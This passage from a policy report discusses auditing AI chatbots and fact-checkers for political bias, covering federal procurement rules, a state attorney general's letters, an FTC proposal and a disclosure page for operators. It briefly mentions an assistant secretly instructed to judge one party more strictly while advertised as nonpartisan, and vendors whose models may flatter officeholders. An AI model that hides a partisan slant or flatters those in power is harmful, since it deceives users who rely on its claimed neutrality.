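The same article cites tests by the Media Research Center, a conservative group whose president says chatbots "can no longer be considered neutral". A left-wing advocacy group would have the opposite incentive. Such groups are good at finding examples of bias because they look hard for them, but they are bad at estimating how common those examples are, so they belong on the adversarial teams. Rating companies have the staff to test regularly, but NewsGuard, for one, sells a product that becomes more valuable when chatbots do badly.

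No single auditor has both the access and the impartiality needed, so it makes sense to split the job. A university could hold the secret claims and run the analysis, teams from both sides could write and challenge claims, and a journalist could watch for unannounced changes. If operators pay, they should pay into a common fund and have no say in who audits them. Each participant should publish the raw verdicts so that a critic who distrusts all of them can redo the calculations.

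### Government as buyer and tester

Governments can demand documents that no other auditor would get, but they also have the most to gain from verdicts that favor them. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires language models bought by federal agencies to be truthful when users ask for facts and to be neutral, nonpartisan tools. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's output unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

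The guidance for carrying out the order must let vendors meet the transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt (Federal Register, 2025). An openly conservative or progressive assistant could therefore comply, while one that hid the same instruction would not. The order bans only intentional slant, so the ban might not apply to Sorrel's filter if the operator had just been careless.

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the White House budget office's guidance, tells agencies to ask vendors for at least an acceptable-use policy, a summary of the model and its tests, help for users and a way to report biased answers. For riskier uses, agencies can also ask for system prompts, the results of bias tests such as paired political prompts, and any prompts, filters or fine-tuning that a reseller has added to somebody else's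 model. The last item describes a customized assistant almost exactly. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

Hickok, whose organization campaigns for AI safeguards, objects that the guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves without requiring independent tests. She adds that agencies have to amend existing contracts only where practicable, although the guidance does say they should amend a contract before extending it. Her organization and others had warned the budget office that Grok violated the order, but the administration kept expanding its use of Grok. If officials overlook slant in a product they like, a neutrality rule applies in practice only to other products.

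The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for other agencies, went further in a draft clause in June 2026. Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements* explains that the draft banned manipulation in favor of "ideological dogma", whether through training data, fine-tuning, retrieved documents or system prompts. The government could run unannounced tests without disclosing its benchmarks in advance. CGP (2026), a contractors' association, commented that firms building on another company's model can't guarantee that model's neutrality. Comparing the assistant with its underlying model would help, because it separates any slant the contractor added from what was already in the model.

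The final clause dropped most of this language. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contractors must now make only "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately. They must also report within seven days any change that materially increases bias. The government keeps the right to test for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government" and can suspend a model at any time. The clause took effect on October 19, 2026, with formal rulemaking to follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

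A day later the Pentagon issued guidance that kept the order's original principles. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that compliance is mandatory and that each part of the department can adapt the guidance's template contract language. None of these rules applies to an assistant that only the public uses.

### When a neutrality test becomes pressure

In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, sent letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta over claims that their chatbots had ranked Trump last when asked to rate the last five presidents on antisemitism. Bailey demanded internal documents and suggested that "manipulated 'fact-checking'" might violate Missouri's consumer law. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*, a critical column, quotes two legal scholars who thought the companies had a strong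 legal position. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that a regulator can't use its powers to coerce private companies into punishing speech the regulator dislikes.

The letters fall well short of the audit protocol above. They rest on a single opinion question, with no repeated runs and no comparison. They could still lead a company to change an answer, because that may be easier than handing over its files.

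Edward Markey, a Democratic senator, made a broader objection when Trump signed the order. In letters to the heads of the large AI companies, Markey (2025) called the effort "factually baseless and patently unconstitutional" and argued that vendors with large federal contracts would avoid any output that might upset the administration. His concern about incentives doesn't depend on whether the models are biased, as he says himself. His claim that the effort is "factually baseless" is harder to defend, since several studies have found that models lean left, at least on questionnaires. Markey's evidence included a post in which Grok wrote that xAI had tried to train it to appeal to the right, but a chatbot's account of its own training isn't reliable.

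The case for official tests is also reasonable. An agency that uses a model to answer citizens' questions has to know whether the model treats them equally, and the vendor's marketing can't establish that. Refusing to test would leave any slant from the developer in place. A government is also entitled to choose what it buys, which is different from telling a company what to offer the public.

The danger depends largely on who sets the standard and whether anyone can check it. "Other factors determined by the Government" could mean almost anything, and a vendor that doesn't know the benchmark may flatter whoever holds office to be safe. The test questions must be secret to prevent cheating, but the scoring rules can be public from the start, and the questions can be published once they are no longer needed. A swap test can also be applied to a rule. If the rule's supporters would object to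 the other party's officials applying the same wording to the same models, it gives officials too much discretion.

### False claims of neutrality

Sorrel's operator promised "nonpartisan fact-checks" but didn't provide them. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. According to Free Press (2026), a media-policy group, the Commission has to show a material misrepresentation or omission likely to mislead reasonable customers. It doesn't have to show that any customer was actually misled.

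In July 2026 the Commission proposed a policy statement that would apply this law to AI companies that distort output for undisclosed ideological ends. Such conduct may contradict what companies have told consumers, explicitly or implicitly, about their systems (FTC, 2026). Earlier cases mostly concerned exaggerated claims about what a product could do (Inside Privacy, *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy*). A company could avoid liability by disclosing its aims "repeatedly, clearly, and conspicuously" (Reed Smith, *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, 2026).

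The comment period closed on July 31, and the comments were divided. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) argued that the integrity of AI systems is a consumer protection issue because people rely on them for legal, financial and medical questions. EFF (2026), a digital-rights group, objected in a joint comment with Public Knowledge and Fight for the Future that the statement would violate the First Amendment by making the Commission decide which answers are accurate enough. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) compared the proposal to the agency's 1978 attempt to limit television ads for sugary foods aimed at children, after which Congress cut back its powers. Sayyed's *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) supported the parts that rest on established law and objected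 to others that depart from it.

The law probably covers the clearest case, in which an operator advertises a nonpartisan checker but secretly instructs it to judge one party more strictly. The false statement is about the operator's own product and can be proved from the prompt, so nobody has to decide which party is right on issues such as taxes. The case is weaker when the operator promised nothing and the regulator has to infer a promise from users' expectations. It is weakest when the only evidence is that officials consider some answers untrue.

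Many real promises fall between these cases. Google told Fox News that Gemini "is designed to offer neutral responses" that favor no ideology or candidate. That describes an aim, so a measured gap of 6 points wouldn't by itself prove it false. Sorrel's "nonpartisan" is also vague, and its operator could say the word meant no affiliation with a party. The promise "We apply the same standard to both parties" would be easier to test and harder to explain away.

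### A one-page disclosure

Operators could spare auditors much of this work by publishing a single page with five items:

- **System prompt:** the full current text, including any instructions that apply only to certain topics.
- **Source list:** every permitted, blocked or preferred website, with the reason for each rule and any date limits.
- **Label definitions:** what each verdict means, who bears the burden of proof and when the tool may decline to answer.
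- **Underlying model:** its exact version, the search tool, and whether the operator has fine-tuned it and on what.
- **Change log:** the date and content of every change to the other four.

A reader could have noticed the budget office missing from Sorrel's source list without an audit or any other item. The change log is the item operators are most likely to neglect, and it is the most useful one after verdicts suddenly change.

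Operators can fairly object that a competitor could copy the prompt, and that a propagandist who knew which websites Sorrel trusts could try to get a story onto one of them. An operator could address the second objection by giving the complete list to an auditor and publishing only the number of sites, their owners and the criteria for including them. That is less useful to readers, who then have to trust the auditor.

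A published page can also be wrong, as xAI's published prompts were in July 2025, so the auditor should check it against the live assistant, just as they would check a leaked prompt.
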